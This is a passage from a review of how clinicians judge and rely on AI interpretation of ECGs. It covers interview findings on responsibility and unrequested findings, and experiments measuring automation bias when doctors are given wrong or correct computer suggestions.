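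A third physician would accept a number alone for CRP, a blood marker of inflammation, but wanted stronger evidence before believing an AI that suggested atrial fibrillation (AF). Doctors can find that evidence for AF on the ECG tracing, but not for the conditions where neural networks add the most.

### Responsibility, lost skills and unrequested findings

One Stockholm physician proposed treating an AI reading like a laboratory result. It would arrive in the doctor's inbox and have no effect until the doctor had weighed it against the rest of the case and signed it. Whoever signed it would be responsible for a wrong diagnosis. Another physician thought that developers should be responsible for whether the software works, and that the doctor could accept responsibility for a decision agreed with the patient.

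The inbox plan could make doctors responsible for results they cannot check, as Allgårdh and colleagues recognise. It would also create work. One of their interviewees expected doctors to have more findings to assess, which is roughly what happened to the primary care teams in EAGLE.

Some of those findings would be unrequested, such as when the software reports a risk of future disease from an ECG done for chest pain or before an operation. One physician compared this with testing for BRCA1 and BRCA2 variants, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and thought it unethical not to tell patients about a risk they could reduce. Another imagined a 22-year-old whose ECG suggested Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, and asked how that person was supposed to live.

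The Huntington's case is far-fetched, but Mayo's AF network already raises the same general problem. It flags people whose ECG is normal, and most of them have no recorded AF. Allgårdh and colleagues note that someone who takes a BRCA test has usually agreed to learn about a risk, while someone who has an ECG in an emergency department has not. They suggest that the case for telling the patient depends on whether the finding is well validated and can be acted on. They also want hospitals to decide in advance who tells the patient and whether patients may decline to hear certain kinds of results.

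Bias also came up in Stockholm, where one physician suggested including extra patients from under-represented groups in the training data. Kraik and colleagues found that the older programs are uneven too, with more wrong readings in people over 60 and false reports of ischemia (a poor blood supply to the heart muscle) linked to body mass index.

The English clinicians did not expect to lose their jobs, but many worried about losing skills. A consultant in anaesthesia and critical care feared that doctors given ready-made diagnoses would become lazy and stop practising ECG reading, but was fairly relaxed about this, reasoning that medicine always loses skills as technology develops. Others thought a program that marked the abnormal parts of a tracing could teach students to read ECGs.

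### Readers who were given a wrong diagnosis

Clinicians who say they ignore the computer may be influenced by it more than they think. Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* with 30 junior doctors at a hospital in Brno, 15 training in cardiology and 15 in other branches of internal medicine. Each doctor read the same 100 ECGs three times, four weeks apart. In one round they had no help. In another, every ECG came with one suggested diagnosis, and the researchers had made half of the suggestions wrong. In the last, every ECG came with four suggestions, one of them correct.

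Both groups accepted the single suggestion almost 90% of the time when it was right. When it was wrong, the trainee cardiologists accepted it 30.7% of the time and the others 42.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians accepted wrong readings at similar rates in ordinary practice. Primary care doctors in Sweden failed to correct 36 of 89 false AF or flutter readings, and *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of false AF readings.

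Wrong suggestions clearly lowered accuracy in this experiment, but it is uncertain by how much. *Automation bias in medicine* (2018), which seems to reanalyse the same 9,000 readings, reports that a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 43% among the trainee cardiologists and 59% among the others. These are probably relative falls, because doctors who accepted 42% of the wrong suggestions can hardly have lost 59 percentage points. Even so, they don't fit the 2017 analysis, which appears to use wrong suggestions as the baseline. There, the odds of a correct answer were 1.40 times as high with no suggestion as with a wrong one. An odds ratio of 1.40 corresponds to a relative fall in accuracy of at most 1 − 1/1.40, or 29%.

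The doctors did much better with four suggestions than with a single wrong one (odds ratio 4.43). Novotny and colleagues think that several suggestions make readers deliberate, whereas one anchors them, and they propose that ECG machines print several possibilities with a likelihood for each. This seems worth trying with neural networks, since they already produce such scores. But the test conditions were favorable, because the right answer was always among the four and everyone had already read the ECGs twice.

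Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 trainee doctors a short case description and one ECG. Some copies included a false computer reading of acute ischemia, and the rest had no reading. The false reading made no significant difference to how the trainees interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, against 10% of those who did not. Among trainees who had themselves diagnosed ischemia, the shares were 54% and 25%. The study used only one ECG, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. It suggests that a doctor can honestly report having read an ECG independently and still treat the patient differently because of the computer's reading.

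Clinicians may still read ECGs better with the computer's help than without it. In *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (2023), Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues had 892 people, from nurses and medical students to trainee cardiologists, read 30 ECGs unaided and then the same 30 with a computer report. Accuracy rose by 15.1% and reading time fell by 52 seconds per ECG. Medical students gained the most accuracy (19.9%) and trainee cardiologists the least (10.9%). Some of the gain may have come from seeing the ECGs a second time.

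The results are compatible because real programs are right far more often than half the time. In the randomised trial of trainees that Lindow and colleagues describe, a correct reading raised accuracy by 15 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 9. If the program is right in a share r of cases, the average change is

15r − 9(1 − r)

which is positive whenever r is above 0.375. Most programs easily clear that bar on an ordinary mix of ECGs. The average doesn't count what each error costs the patient, though.

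Physicians also reject some correct advice. In *Tell Me or Show Me?*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) asked 23 physicians in Würzburg to diagnose nine ECGs, three with no help, three with the relevant segments marked in colour and three with a written diagnosis. The help was always correct, though the physicians were told only that it came from a very good but imperfect algorithm. They scored 56% unaided, 66% with the markings and 80% with the written diagnosis, so they still lost a fifth of the marks when given the right answer. Only the difference between the written diagnosis and no help was statistically significant.

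Fourteen of the 23 Würzburg physicians preferred the written diagnosis, and only four or five preferred the markings. Many found the markings distracting and hard to ignore. With the markings, the physicians spent more time looking at the right segments but were no more accurate. This fits the English clinicians' indifference to full explanations better than it fits their liking for coloured pictures, though the Würzburg physicians had to work with the markings instead of just commenting on them.

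Written explanations may be riskier. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large experiment on clinical decision support that included clinicians, found that they led to severe over-reliance on the AI.

### Experience, training and skill

Experience seems to protect doctors from wrong advice, but only partly. The best figures come from a breast X-ray experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which 27 radiologists received suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The ECG experiments tested mainly trainees, so it is less clear how far wrong advice would sway senior cardiologists.

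In records from Los Angeles, Chiu and colleagues found that doctors with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of the program's reports, and those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%. They describe a rising trend, but doctors with over 36 years' experience changed only 28.4%. The records don't show which changes were right, so a low rate could mean either undue trust or sensible restraint.

Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues recommend teaching clinicians how AI works, which may help but is unlikely to be enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult a chatbot about written cases. Those whose chatbot gave deliberately flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose chatbot gave sound advice.

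The fear of losing skill is harder to test. These experiments measured the immediate effect of a suggestion on a reading, and none followed doctors over years of using a program. Allgårdh and colleagues support their concern with the Swedish AF study, which they say found that primary care physicians misclassified cardiac events in nearly half of cases. That figure seems to come from the 36 false computer readings that doctors failed to correct, so it measures how often they accepted the computer's mistakes, not their general ability to read ECGs. Unaided skill is not high anyway, at least early in a career. The Würzburg physicians, with an average of four years' experience, scored 56% without help.

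### What 35 interviews can show

Interviews with 35 people can show what reasons clinicians give, but not how common each reason is. Suppose 15 of the 23 English clinicians had put accuracy before explanation. Even with a random sample, which this wasn't, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 45% to 81%. In Stockholm, the researchers recruited four physicians directly and found the other eight through them, so the group may have shared workplaces and opinions. Allgårdh and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their questions were leading, because they introduced possible worries about AI instead of waiting for the physicians to raise them. The list of concerns is better evidence of what doctors will agree is a problem than of what keeps them from using a network.

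Recent surveys don't fill the gap. DHInsights (2026) reports American Medical Association figures showing that more than 80% of doctors use AI and 17% use it for diagnosis, but these cover AI of every kind. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* (Chan, Kirubaharan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 32 studies, found that family doctors worried about accuracy, transparency, legal liability and loss of skill. Nearly half of those studies were qualitative, and the review excluded work that dealt only with ECG prediction tools. Doctors in the review were more willing to accept AI when they kept the final decision and the software fitted into the patient record, and poor integration with existing systems was a major barrier.
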